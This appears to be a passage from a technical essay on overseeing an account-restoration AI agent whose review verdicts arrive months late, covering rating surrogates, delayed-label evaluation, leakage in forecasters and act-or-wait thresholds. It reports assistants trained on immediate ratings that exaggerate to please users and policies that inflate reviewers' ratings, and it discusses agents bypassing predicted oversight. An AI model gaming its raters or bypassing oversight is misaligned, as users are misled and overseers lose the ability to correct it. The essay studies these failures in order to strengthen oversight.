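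Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two assistants in 10 shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant before and after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
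| Actual score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received similar immediate ratings, although one was far worse for its users. This clearly violates Prentice's condition, because conversations with similar ratings led to very different results depending on which assistant the person had used. Liang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a person's immediate rating and actual score for the assistant trained on immediate ratings, but did find one for the other assistant. Training on the ratings had apparently destroyed much of their value for predicting the actual score.

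The simulation does not have to be perfect to remove the assistant's incentive to exaggerate. If the assistant describes a product as better than it is, the customer may become too optimistic, but the simulator's output about the product stays the same. The assistant would still learn some wrong lessons from an inaccurate simulator.

The evidence is limited to simple consequences. The simulator could look up in a table whether a product had the required feature. It is much harder to simulate whether a restored account will defraud someone. The human participants also chose from a fixed set of questions and received answers that the models had generated in advance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with several stages would need more elaborate simulations.

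An operator could instead use real hindsight by having the first-look reviewer wait a week and read the account's new posts before rating the decision. That rating should be closer to the panel's verdict and depend less on the agent's summary. But half of all approvals arrive within a week anyway, so the main benefit would be earlier warning of objections.

### When a quick rating is worth having

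Ratings are safest to use alongside verdicts on the same policy. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that early signals can make an estimate more precise without satisfying Prentice's condition, as long as some of the true outcomes are available. In the account example, the operator would rate all 1,000 daily decisions, take the panel's objection rates for audited "fine" and "doubtful" cases, and average the two rates, weighting each by how common that rating is. The estimate would be right on average under any policy, because it uses verdicts on the new policy's own decisions.

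The rating then affects only the precision. Under the present policy, rating every case would improve precision as much as collecting about 64% more verdicts. Under policy A or B, where the rating predicts the verdict less well, the gain would be only about 20%. This assumes that the audited cases were chosen at random and that their verdicts have arrived, so the rating adds precision when reviews are limited but does not shorten the wait.

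An early rating may add nothing. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, prove that immediate signals do not improve worst-case regret if the link between signal and loss can change arbitrarily. If the link is fixed, the signals help when they have fewer possible values than there are rounds of delay. With four actions, three possible ratings and a delay of 200 rounds, regret over *n* rounds grows roughly in proportion to √(7*n*) instead of √(204*n*), ignoring logarithms. A reviewer's free-text note has far more than 200 possible values, so it would not help in this way unless the operator first sorted the notes into a few categories.

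How informative a rating is also depends on how often people change their minds after thinking longer. In the 2018 study of fast and slow judgments, they did so less often than expected.

Ratings are most likely to mislead when a policy changes them through a different mechanism from the one that linked them to verdicts in the past. A participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. Sending users a notification every seven days would raise day-7 activity without necessarily affecting day-60 activity. Policy A similarly raises first-look ratings without necessarily improving verdicts, and training an agent to get good ratings would favor such policies.

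The workshop participants agreed that validating a surrogate requires at least some long-run experiments, though even a few are valuable. For policy A, 11 days of random audits would send the panel about 100 cases marked fine. The index predicts seven or eight objections among them, but the panel would eventually make about 14, a difference of 2.6 standard errors. The operator would need several months to collect most of those verdicts. It should repeat the check whenever the agent changes how it writes its summaries, since a rating that passed under one style may fail under the next.

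## Measuring a predictor before the verdicts are in

The oversight predictor needs checking against verdicts as much as the first-look ratings do, and the wait for those verdicts is just as long. If the operator retrains the predictor every week, today's version will be about 25 versions out of date by the time the panel has answered nearly all of today's cases.

### What finished cases measure

An operator can group finished cases by verdict date or decision date, but both distort the evaluation. If the panel's intake is steady, the verdicts that arrive in one week contain the right mix of approvals and objections. But the objections concern decisions made 60 days earlier on average, so they test versions of the predictor that are no longer in use. Scoring last month's decisions tests newer forecasts, but most of that month's objections have yet to arrive.

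The month-old batch of 1,000 reviewed cases has 79 objections, 760 approvals and 161 cases pending. The predictor that flags 60% of the decisions that will draw an objection and 5% of the others is right on 88% of the whole batch and 92% of the finished cases. Always predicting approval would score 80% on the whole batch and 91% on the finished cases, so the predictor's lead over that baseline is 8 points on the whole batch but only about 1 point on the finished cases.

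By contrast, the finished cases understate *precision*, the share of flagged decisions that draw an objection. It is 55% among the finished cases and 75% in the whole batch. An operator might conclude that the predictor raises too many false alarms and make it flag fewer decisions, even though 73 of the 75 flagged cases still pending will end in an objection.

### Waiting for a whole cohort

The cleanest remedy is to store the forecasts for a fixed group of decisions and wait for the verdicts before scoring any of them. One month of audits gives 300 cases, about 60 of them objections. After 180 days, when 95% of the objections have arrived, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for accuracy and 6 for recall. The result describes the predictor as it was six months earlier, but any quicker method should be checked against it.

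Rare kinds of case need a longer record. If no verdict on some kind of violation has arrived, the predictor's recall for it is 0 divided by 0. Common software silently reports this as zero, whereas Prati and Ribeiro de Faria recommend reporting no value. They also derive how many recent decisions the record must cover to make such a gap unlikely:

*W* ≥ Δ + ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − *pb*)).

Δ is a fixed delay measured in decisions, *p* is the share of decisions of the rare kind, *b* is the chance of review, and δ is the acceptable chance of seeing no verdict on that kind. For a kind that makes up 2% of cases, with a 1% chance of review, a 60-day delay and δ = 5%, the second term is about 15,000 decisions, or 15 days at 1,000 decisions a day. The delay adds 60 days, so the record must cover about 75 days of decisions.

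If the delays varied exponentially around the same average, 48 days would be enough, because some verdicts would come early. But a single verdict is very little evidence about recall. With the fixed delay, the operator would need about 139 days to have a 95% chance of at least ten. The rule also depends on violations arriving independently. In a real record of card payments, Prati and Ribeiro de Faria found no fraud in 38% of windows of 1,000 payments, compared with the 18% expected if frauds were independent, because frauds came in bursts.

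### Scoring the same case several times

With weekly retraining, a case that waits 60 days can get nine forecasts before its verdict. *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification* (Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, 2020) proposes measures that summarise such a series, alongside the usual scores for the initial forecast and for the last one before the label. The importance of the initial forecast depends on the problem, and for an agent that acts immediately, it matters more than the later ones.

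Comparing forecasts by their age in days is misleading when delays vary. Nearly all cases still pending after 60 days will end in objections, so a score for 60-day-old cases covers a different group from a score for new ones. The operator can avoid this by dividing each case's wait into, say, five equal stages, so that every case contributes to every stage. The length of the wait is known only once the verdict arrives, so this method adds detail to an evaluation but can't produce one sooner.

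Forecasts can also improve just because time passes. Under full reporting, a predictor that used only a case's waiting time could raise its forecast from 20% to 75% after 30 days and still be calibrated. This improvement doesn't help on the day of the decision, or with the 990 daily decisions that nobody reviews. To find out how much newer training data has helped, the operator should withhold the waiting time from the predictor.

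### Filling in the missing verdicts

Prati and Ribeiro de Faria offer a way to include pending cases immediately, which they call an interim estimate:

1. When a decision comes in, the predictor gives it a score. A calibration map, fitted to cases whose verdicts have arrived, turns the score into a probability of objection.
2. The case enters the performance counts in fractions. If the predictor flagged it and the probability is 70%, it counts as 0.7 of a correct flag and 0.3 of a false alarm.
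3. The evaluator stores these fractions. When the verdict arrives, it subtracts them and adds the real result.
4. If no verdict ever comes, the fractions stay in the counts and lose influence as the case ages.

When a probability is used in place of each missing verdict, the error in the number of objections is the difference between how many objections those cases eventually produce and the sum of their probabilities. If 161 pending cases will produce 121 objections and their probabilities add up to 100, the count is 21 too low. The errors on individual cases cancel on average if the probabilities are calibrated among the cases without a verdict. Calibration over all cases guarantees this only if, among cases with the same score and forecast, whether a verdict has arrived is unrelated to whether it is an objection.

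The panel breaks that condition because its objections are slow. For the month-old batch, the estimates would be:

| | Objection rate | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished cases only | 9.4% | 92% | 60% | 55% |
| Pending cases filled in with probabilities from the day of decision | 14.3% | 90% | 72% | 65% |
| Pending cases filled in with probabilities updated for the wait | 20% | 88% | 60% | 75% |
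| All verdicts in | 20% | 88% | 60% | 75% |

On the day of the decision, the probability of an objection is 75% for a flagged case and 9.5% for any other. Among the cases still pending after 30 days, 97% of the flagged and 56% of the others will end in an objection, because most approvals have already arrived. Filling in the pending cases with the day-of-decision probabilities therefore adds only 64 objections instead of 121. Most of the shortfall is in objections that the predictor missed, with 8 added instead of 48. This raises the recall estimate to 72%, although the finished cases alone gave the correct 60%.

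Updating the probabilities with a model of the delay solves the problem in this example if the operator knows the delays and flagged cases take as long as others to receive a verdict. Prati and Ribeiro de Faria keep the original probability so that they can later subtract exactly what they added, which suits a fast stream. An operator with 200 pending cases can instead recompute everything each week.

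Their own experiments show a similar pattern. In a simulated credit stream, the system learned the outcome of every case it approved but of only 10% of those it flagged, so recall measured on the known outcomes was 43 percentage points too low. Filling in calibrated probabilities for the missing outcomes reduced the error to about 1 point. Across eight sets of probabilities, some deliberately miscalibrated, the remaining error closely tracked calibration error, with each 10 points of calibration error shifting the recall estimate by about 3.5 points.

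Filling in the missing outcomes only partly corrected recall when the delay depended on the label. With positive labels arriving after 60 steps on average and negative ones after 5, recall was still 9 points too high. When every label eventually arrived, with the same delays, recall computed from the known outcomes alone was nearly right, and filling in the missing ones made it 5.5 points too high.

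Prati and Ribeiro de Faria also used two real datasets, on card fraud and network attacks, and simulated the delays and a 10% audit of flagged cases. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, over 15 runs.

| Data | Measure | Known labels only | Probabilities filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, no delay | Recall | −43 | −1 |
| Card fraud, average delay of 300 steps | Recall | −42 | −14 |
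| Network attacks, no delay | Recall | −24 | 0 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Specificity | +4 | −7 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Precision | 0 | −9 |

Inverse-probability weighting with the exact audit probabilities kept all these errors within about half a point. An operator that samples its own audits knows those probabilities, so weighting is the safer choice when there are enough verdicts. The weighted recall estimate became very erratic when its effective memory held fewer than two frauds.

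The calibration step is essential. In one run on the fraud data, the model's raw scores replaced the missing labels. The estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.947, but the true value was 0.012. The missing labels all belonged to transactions the model had flagged, so its high scores for them counted as evidence that the flags were right.

Even calibrated probabilities can't fully replace verdicts. If every verdict takes 60 days and the evaluation covers only the last 30, the evaluation consists entirely of the predictor's own forecasts. Likewise, if the operator filled in missing verdicts for all 1,000 daily decisions, more than 99% of the result would come from the predictor being tested.

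### Correcting forecasts with a random sample

*Prediction-powered inference* also uses forecasts for every decision, but it measures their average error on a random sample and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, call this correction the rectifier. With *f* for a forecast and *Y* for a verdict, the estimated objection rate is

average *f* over all decisions − average (*f* − *Y*) over audited decisions.

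Suppose the predicted chance of an objection averages 12% over all decisions. In the audited sample it averages 13%, but overseers objected to 18% of the decisions. The sample's forecasts were therefore 5 points too low on average, so the estimated objection rate over all decisions is 12% + 5% = 17%. This is below the sample's 18% because the audited decisions happened to have forecasts 1 point higher than the overall average.

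This is the doubly robust estimate for an audit in which every decision has the same chance of review. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula as the difference estimator. What Angelopoulos and colleagues provide is a general way to calculate confidence intervals that remain valid however bad the predictor is. For an average, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*),

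where σ² means variance, *n* is the number of audited verdicts and *N* the number of decisions with forecasts. Suppose the operator has 600 verdicts and 60,000 decisions from the same 60 days, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the forecasts themselves have one of 0.20. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.09/600 + 0.04/60,000), or 2.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 14.6% to 19.4%. The 600 verdicts alone would give a margin of 3.1 points, and matching 2.4 without forecasts would take about 980 verdicts.

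The rectifier also shows the predictor's average error, which here is an underestimate of somewhere between 2.6 and 7.4 points. It doesn't measure how well the predictor ranks cases. To check that, the operator has to compare individual forecasts with verdicts.

Poor forecasts can widen the interval. If they had a standard deviation of 0.30 and no relation to the verdicts, the margin would be 3.9 points, wider than if the operator ignored them. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a version that adapts to the quality of the forecasts by multiplying each one by a weight λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. Setting λ = 0 uses only the verdicts, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. With λ = 0.5, the estimate in the example is 6% − 6.5% + 18% = 17.5%. Any fixed λ gives an estimate that is right on average, so the operator can choose the one with the narrowest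 interval.

Here too, the predictor must be trained on different verdicts from those used to correct it. Setting aside half of the 600 verdicts would leave less data for both training and testing. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) avoids this by training several predictors, each on most of the verdicts, and testing each on the rest. This method gave narrower and more stable intervals than setting some labels aside.

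None of this shortens the wait for verdicts. If the operator used only the finished cases in the month-old batch, a perfectly calibrated predictor with an average forecast of 20% would seem to overestimate objections by 7 points, and correcting for this would wrongly lower the estimate to 13%. To avoid this, the operator must either sample from cases old enough to be finished or weight the finished cases to account for the delay. Fast-tracking one random case a day would also work, but a month's 30 verdicts would give a margin of almost 11 points, so they could reveal only a very large error.

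### Checks that need no verdicts

Some errors are visible in the forecasts themselves. If a language model gives a 70% chance that the panel will object and, in a separate prompt, a 40% chance that it will approve, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests ten consistency rules, including one for conditional forecasts. If a model gives a 40% chance that an account belongs to a coordinated network, and a 90% chance of an objection if it does, then it must give a 36% chance that both are true.

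To put violations of different rules on one scale, they calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a question and its opposite, with forecasts *a* and *b*, it is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

Forecasts of 70% and 40% add up to 110% and score 0.011, just above the 0.01 threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 98% and 12% also add up to 110%, but they score 0.045 because a 10-point error matters more near certainty.

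The team applied these checks to models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the results with the models' squared errors once the events had happened. More consistent models were generally more accurate. For some checks, such as the one on conditional forecasts, the correlation was above 0.9, while others gave little information about accuracy. An operator could therefore use consistency to choose between candidate predictors as soon as they are available.

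Training a predictor to pass the checks would be a mistake, because only verdicts can show whether its forecasts match the panel's judgments. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make related answers fit together, the adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but not on the others, and they were no more accurate. A predictor can pass the first check perfectly by giving every case a 20% chance of objection and an 80% chance of approval, or by consistently applying last year's rules.

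### Testing on old cases

A *back-test* runs today's predictor on old cases whose verdicts are known, so it gives a score within hours. The test is fair only if the predictor has no information from after each decision. To test a forecast for 1 June, for example, the operator should train only on verdicts that had arrived by then, and treat an April case that drew an objection on 20 June as pending. Splitting all finished cases at random into training and test sets breaks this rule. If half of the 1,200 ticket resellers affected by one ruling end up in the training set, the predictor has already learned the ruling it is supposed to forecast.

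Case files can contain later information too. Today's copy of a file may list complaints that users made after the decision, or show that staff suspended the account again because the panel objected, so the operator has to save each file as the agent saw it. Web searches are harder to control. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) limited a search to pages from January to September 2024 and got one, supposedly from 14 January, about a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Correctly dated pages can also leak information through their ranking. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

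The choice of test cases can reveal the answer. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a forecaster on an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found similar flaws in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another. A back-test on the panel's finished month-old cases would likewise favour a predictor that leans towards approval. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. For the panel, that means cases at least 180 days old, and even then a few objections will be missing.

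A language model may also have read the verdict during training. The Oversight Board publishes its decisions, so a model trained after June 2026 could have learned how the Board ruled in its first case about an account ban. Developers give a cutoff date for training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting in November 2023 when it was told that its cutoff was November. It could have guessed the date, since the press had discussed the meeting in advance. The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff.

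*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a common test for this kind of leakage doesn't work. The test checks whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after each model's cutoff, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. A model has more relevant knowledge about events close to its cutoff, so its accuracy declines with time even if it has memorised nothing. The paper proves that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage, however many questions the test includes.

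Even a partial memory of a ruling can distort a predictor's score. Suppose that, without leakage, a predictor would have given a 20% chance of an objection that did occur, for a squared error of 0.64. If a trace of the ruling in the training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.16. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error. The error can fall most where the forecast without leakage would have been most wrong, so leakage especially hides a predictor's failures on surprising verdicts.

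Zhang and Stadie confirmed this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removing the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document that stated the outcome lowered the other copy's squared error by about 0.01, and 64 documents lowered it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the effect was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth.

Measuring leakage in a real model requires outside information. One option is to look for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to subtract the change seen in a comparable model that cannot have read the answers. When four leading models were compared with other companies' models, none showed a significant drop at its own cutoff, but the test could not reliably detect effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. A more sensitive comparison,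 using forecasts that older OpenAI models had made before the events, showed a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. An operator can build the same kind of archive for its own predictor by logging every forecast on the day of the decision.

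## Whether to act before the verdict arrives

Even a forecast that has done well in every test gives only a probability, and the agent has to decide today what to do with a suspended account. It can restore the account at once, restore it in a way it can undo later, keep it suspended until the panel rules, or ask one reviewer for a faster, partial check. The best choice depends on how likely an objection is and how much harm a mistake or a delay would do.

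### The act-or-wait threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the panel would object to restoring the account, *h* the harm if the agent restores it anyway, *c* the cost of each day that the account holder waits, and *D* the expected wait in days. Acting now costs *p* × *h* on average and waiting costs *c* × *D*, so the agent should act now if

*p* × *h* < *c* × *D*, or *p* < *cD*/*h*.

If *h* is 5,000 euros, *c* is 3 euros and *D* is 20 days, waiting costs 60 euros and the threshold is 60/5,000 = 1.2%. If the agent can undo a restoration for 200 euros, and a harmful account does 10 euros of damage a day for the 60 days an average objection takes, a mistake costs 200 + 600 = 800 euros and the threshold rises to 60/800 = 7.5%.

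A quick check falls between acting and waiting. Suppose one reviewer takes a day and costs 10 euros. The reviewer stops 80% of the restorations that the panel would reject, but also 10% of the others. The agent restores accounts that pass and waits for the panel on the rest. The expected costs in euros are:

| | 0.3% chance of an objection | 2% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore permanently | 15 | 100 | 500 |
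| Restore, and undo after an objection | 2 | 16 | 80 |
| Quick check, then restore permanently or wait | 22 | 40 | 123 |
| Wait for the panel | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the agent cannot undo a restoration, it should act when the chance is below about 0.5%, run the quick check when it is between about 0.5% and 3.9%, and wait when it is higher.

The formula assumes a 20-day wait for every case, which is the average when 20% of cases draw an objection. Approvals take 10 days and objections 60, so a case with a chance *p* of an objection has an expected wait of 10 + 50*p* days. Using this expected wait lowers the two thresholds from 1.2% and 7.5% to 0.6% and 4.6%. The formula also counts waiting as a loss even when the account deserves to stay suspended, and it uses one average for all possible harms.

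A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a verdict is coming. For 990 of the 1,000 daily decisions, none is, so the account stays suspended indefinitely unless the agent acts. A year's suspension costs the holder of an acceptable account 1,095 euros. Restoring the account is cheaper than leaving it suspended for a year whenever the chance of an objection is below 18%, even if the agent can never undo the restoration.

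In the earlier examples, even the decisions the predictor does not flag have a 9.5% chance of an objection, so the agent should wait on every case if a verdict is coming. If no review will ever take place, the agent should restore the 840 accounts a day that the predictor does not flag.

A forecast that is slightly too low can also lead to the wrong choice. At a forecast of 1%, the expected harm of a permanent restoration is 50 euros, so the agent acts. If the true rate is 3%, the expected harm is 150 euros, which is 90 more than waiting would have cost. With 600 such decisions a day, the daily loss is 54,000 euros. Audits would cover 300 of these decisions in 50 days, and the panel would object to about nine instead of the expected three, but those objections take another 60 days on average to arrive. If the agent can undo its decisions, acting is still the right choice despite the same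 error, because the expected harm is 3% of 800 euros, or 24 euros, which is less than the cost of waiting.

The operator could require evidence before it lets the agent act on a group of low forecasts. To be 95% confident that the objection rate is below 1.2%, it would need 249 audited cases with no objections. For a threshold of 7.5%, it would need 39. These cases must be old enough for nearly all objections to have arrived.

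### Actions the agent can undo

Being able to undo a decision helps only if someone finds out it was wrong. The 60 days of damage in the calculation apply only to the ten decisions a day that the panel reviews. A harmful account among the other 990 can stay up indefinitely, and at 10 euros a day it does 5,000 euros of damage in 500 days, as much as the irreversible mistake. The operator can shorten the time such accounts stay up by rechecking similar accounts after each objection, and by running the latest predictor on old decisions that the agent can still reverse.

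The agent can also limit what a restored account may do. Suppose it blocks payments and bulk messages for the first two months, which cuts the daily damage from 10 euros to 2 but costs each account holder an average of 20 euros in inconvenience. A mistake then costs 200 + 120 = 320 euros, and acting is cheaper than waiting if 320*p* + 20 < 60, or *p* is below 12.5%. Acting would now be cheaper for the decisions that the predictor does not flag, which have a 9.5% chance of an objection.

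The agent cannot undo some effects, such as a fraudulent payment that has left the victim's bank or a home address that a harasser has published. An operator should therefore apply the threshold to each permission separately, because restoring someone's access to payments can cause different harms from restoring their old photographs.

### The case for acting on predicted verdicts

The threshold treats acting early as a gamble that is sometimes worth taking. Paul Christiano's argument for the counterfactual loop, in which an agent follows forecasts of what a human would say if asked, is more ambitious. It can be laid out in four steps:

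1. The predictor forecasts what the overseer would say about each decision.
2. Audited decisions are representative of the rest, because chance selects them.
3. The agent treats the forecast as if the overseer had just given that answer.
4. Therefore, if a decision goes wrong, either the forecast was wrong or the overseer would have allowed the decision too.

Christiano draws the conclusion for strong predictors, which would rarely make mistakes. He argues that even with a weak predictor, the system's failures would at least not come from a difference between its preferences and its overseer's.

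The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't limit how often things go wrong or how badly. Even the first premise can fail if the agent uses only the most likely verdict. In an example from a comment on Arbital, a human would say something important in at least one of 100 rounds of instructions. The best guess for any single round is that the human won't say it, but a predictor that makes this guess every time will never produce the remark, which could be catastrophic. Using probabilities avoids part of this problem, but the agent should apply the threshold to the whole plan and not to each step. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of an objection, the chance of at least one objection is 63%.

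A year of representative audits will probably miss a serious mistake that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, but such mistakes can still account for most of the cost. If each one does 10 million euros of harm, they add an average of 1,000 euros per decision, while waiting costs 60 euros. A predictor trained without any examples of these mistakes may be unable to identify which decisions carry this risk.

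The third premise depends on the agent's cooperation. Christiano acknowledges that a flexible system would have many opportunities to bypass the human, and that replacing the human with a forecast of the human's judgment does not change this.

Christiano's conclusion also allows for mistakes that the overseer would have made. But a panel that actually reviewed hundreds of similar cases might notice by the tenth that something was wrong. The predictor forecasts the verdicts of a panel that has seen only the audited cases, and that panel may never see enough similar cases to change its mind.

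When objections arrive late, the agent can repeat a mistake many times before the operator learns of it. The agent makes 60,000 decisions before an average objection arrives. Suppose a new scam accounts for 1% of decisions, and neither the agent nor the predictor recognises it. The audit samples one such case every ten days on average. The first objection has an even chance of arriving within 31 days, and by day 31 the agent has restored about 310 scam accounts. The operator may also need more than one objection to recognise a new pattern.

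Some of these objections have good replies. To address the one about rare disasters, the operator can require an actual verdict before any action that is both irreversible and very harmful, whatever verdict is predicted. If the agent proposes five such actions a day, reviewing them would take up half the panel's capacity.

When errors are likely to occur together, the operator can cap the number of decisions that depend on the same unanswered question. In the earlier example about ticket resellers, the agent made 1,200 decisions while it waited 60 days for one ruling. Suppose the predictor had given a 1% chance of an objection. Each restoration would fall below the 1.2% threshold and go ahead, but if the panel objected, all 1,200 would be wrong and the loss would be 6 million euros. A cap of 50 open decisions would limit the loss to 250,000 euros. The threshold alone can't limit it this way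 because it is based only on the average cost.

Christiano replies that the realistic alternative is often a hurried human. The Arbital essay points out that a predicted overseer can be better than a real one because the predicted overseer has longer to think. When people must decide quickly or under emotional pressure, even a weak predictor might do better. Christiano proposes testing this directly by recording the context of past decisions and comparing how well the AI and a human predict the result of a long deliberation. For the panel, the operator could give a reviewer 20 seconds on each of 300 old cases and check whether the reviewer or the predictor matched more of the eventual verdicts.

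The closest evidence is Baig and colleagues' study of research proposals, which favours the human experts. But they had read the proposals carefully and discussed them, so the study does not show how well a hurried reviewer would have done.

### Deferring to a reviewer

An agent that can ask for help needs a rule for when to ask. In *learning to defer*, a system learns which cases to handle itself and which to pass to an expert, who may be a person or another model. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the basic condition, which is that asking an expert is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee.

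The standard method defers to the expert when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. When the expert is the panel, this comparison is trivial because the panel's verdict is correct by definition, so the only reasons not to ask are cost and delay. The comparison matters for a quick check by one reviewer, whose accuracy may vary during the day.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. A model that is 78% likely to be right about a healthy case should defer to such a radiologist early in the morning but not late in the morning. The paper's system uses a record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it beat standard methods on image classification,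 chest X-rays and hate speech.

The operator could not use such a record in the same way, because it would learn whether this morning's quick checks were right only when the panel ruled weeks later. It could instead use something it knows immediately, such as how many hours the reviewer has worked.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a problem closer to the panel's. A system decides whether to accept each of a language model's answers or send it to an expert with a queue. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends it to the expert, and only once the expert has finished. It measures confidence by how many of 20 answers to the same question agree.

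In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round. Even with an empty queue, the expected penalty for deferring is at least 0.25 + 0.03 × 0.65/0.35 = 0.31, so the system should never defer an answer that is at least 69% likely to be right. This threshold falls as the queue gets longer, because each new case delays the ones behind it. An operator whose review panel has a backlog should likewise let the agent act on somewhat riskier cases.

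How well this works depends on the confidence measure. On medical exam questions, unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger of two models and 68% for the smaller. A system that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much regret as the best learning method. Regret here is the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies. On two sets of maths problems, where agreement was more informative, the same system was competitive.

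A system that learns from its own deferrals can also stop learning too soon. Suppose answers with a certain level of agreement are right 60% of the time, but the first five that the expert reviews are all right, which has an 8% chance. A system that relies on the observed average will accept all such answers from then on and get no more labels that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. After five correct answers out of five, that estimate is only 6% for a run of 100,000 rounds, so the system keeps deferring. The estimate would need 39 correct answers in a row to pass the 69% threshold.

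A random audit gives further protection because it also produces labels for cases the agent handles alone. Conditions in the experiments are otherwise more favourable than the panel's, since the expert is always right and the model's accuracy at each level of agreement never changes.

### Confidence sets when verdicts are late

Deferral rules need reliable probabilities. *Conformal prediction* uses a predictor's scores but does not require them to be calibrated. It gives each case a set of possible verdicts, sized so that the sets contain the true verdict at a chosen rate. For the panel, the set can be "approval", "objection" or both. An agent could follow a rule of acting only when the set contains approval alone.

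Online versions make later sets larger when a set misses the true verdict and slightly smaller when a set contains it. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that when each outcome arrives τ rounds late, the method behaves like τ separate copies running in rotation. With a target miss rate of 10% and a correction size of 0.05, their formula guarantees that the average miss rate after *T* rounds is within 19τ/*T* of the target.

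In one year of audits, *T* is 3,650. The guarantee is within 0.5 percentage points when the delay is one round, but within 104 points when it is 200 rounds (20 days), which guarantees nothing. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also has constants that grow in proportion to the longest delay, and *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles delay by running separate copies in rotation.

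A single shared threshold can do much better. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives a bound of (1/η + *d* + 1)/*T* for such a method, where η is the size of each correction, *d* is the longest delay, *T* is the number of rounds and scores lie between 0 and 1. With a correction of 0.05 and a longest delay of 200 rounds, the bound over 3,650 rounds is (20 + 201)/3,650, or 6 percentage points. If some verdicts take 180 days, it rises to 50 points.

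When sets share one threshold, many go out before the effect of a correction is visible. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that this can make the corrections overshoot. Suppose the sets suddenly miss 30% of verdicts instead of the targeted 10%. Each verdict raises the threshold by an average of 0.05 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.01. The first verdict on a corrected set arrives only after 200 rounds, but after 100 verdicts the threshold has already moved across the whole range of scores. Every set then contains both possible verdicts, so the agent stops acting. Smaller corrections reduce the overshoot but take longer to reach the target.

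How much a delay matters also depends on how quickly old errors lose their relevance. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simplest model, where each error partly carries over into the next, errors 60 days apart have a correlation of 74% if past errors remain informative for 200 days, but only 5% if they do so for 20 days. The ratio explained performance well in that model, but less well when errors varied in size or switched between regimes. An operator could expect late corrections to help if the panel's leniency drifts over a year, but not if it depends on who is on duty that week.

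These guarantees cover the average error rate over all cases, but the agent needs the error rate for the cases on which it acts. Suppose the sets omit the panel's verdict in 5% of 1,000 decisions, and all 50 misses are among the 700 cases whose set contains only "approval". The panel would then object to about 7% of the decisions on which the agent acts. The long-run average can also be correct even if the sets are much too small during the month after a rule change.

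Wang and Simeone also study systems that can track only a few pending cases at a time. In a question-answering test, feedback took 30 rounds on average. A method that kept only the most recent cases received almost no feedback when it could track four or fewer, because it dropped them before the feedback arrived. Wang and Simeone's method tracks randomly chosen cases for longer and gives their results more weight. Its error rate approached the target as it tracked more cases, and with room for 32, its sets were nearly as small as those of a method that tracked every case. Longer delays made the sets larger.

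A panel with a full backlog should take fewer new cases, chosen at random, and finish the old ones. If it closed the oldest cases to make room, it would mostly lose objections.

### Provisional predictions as training labels

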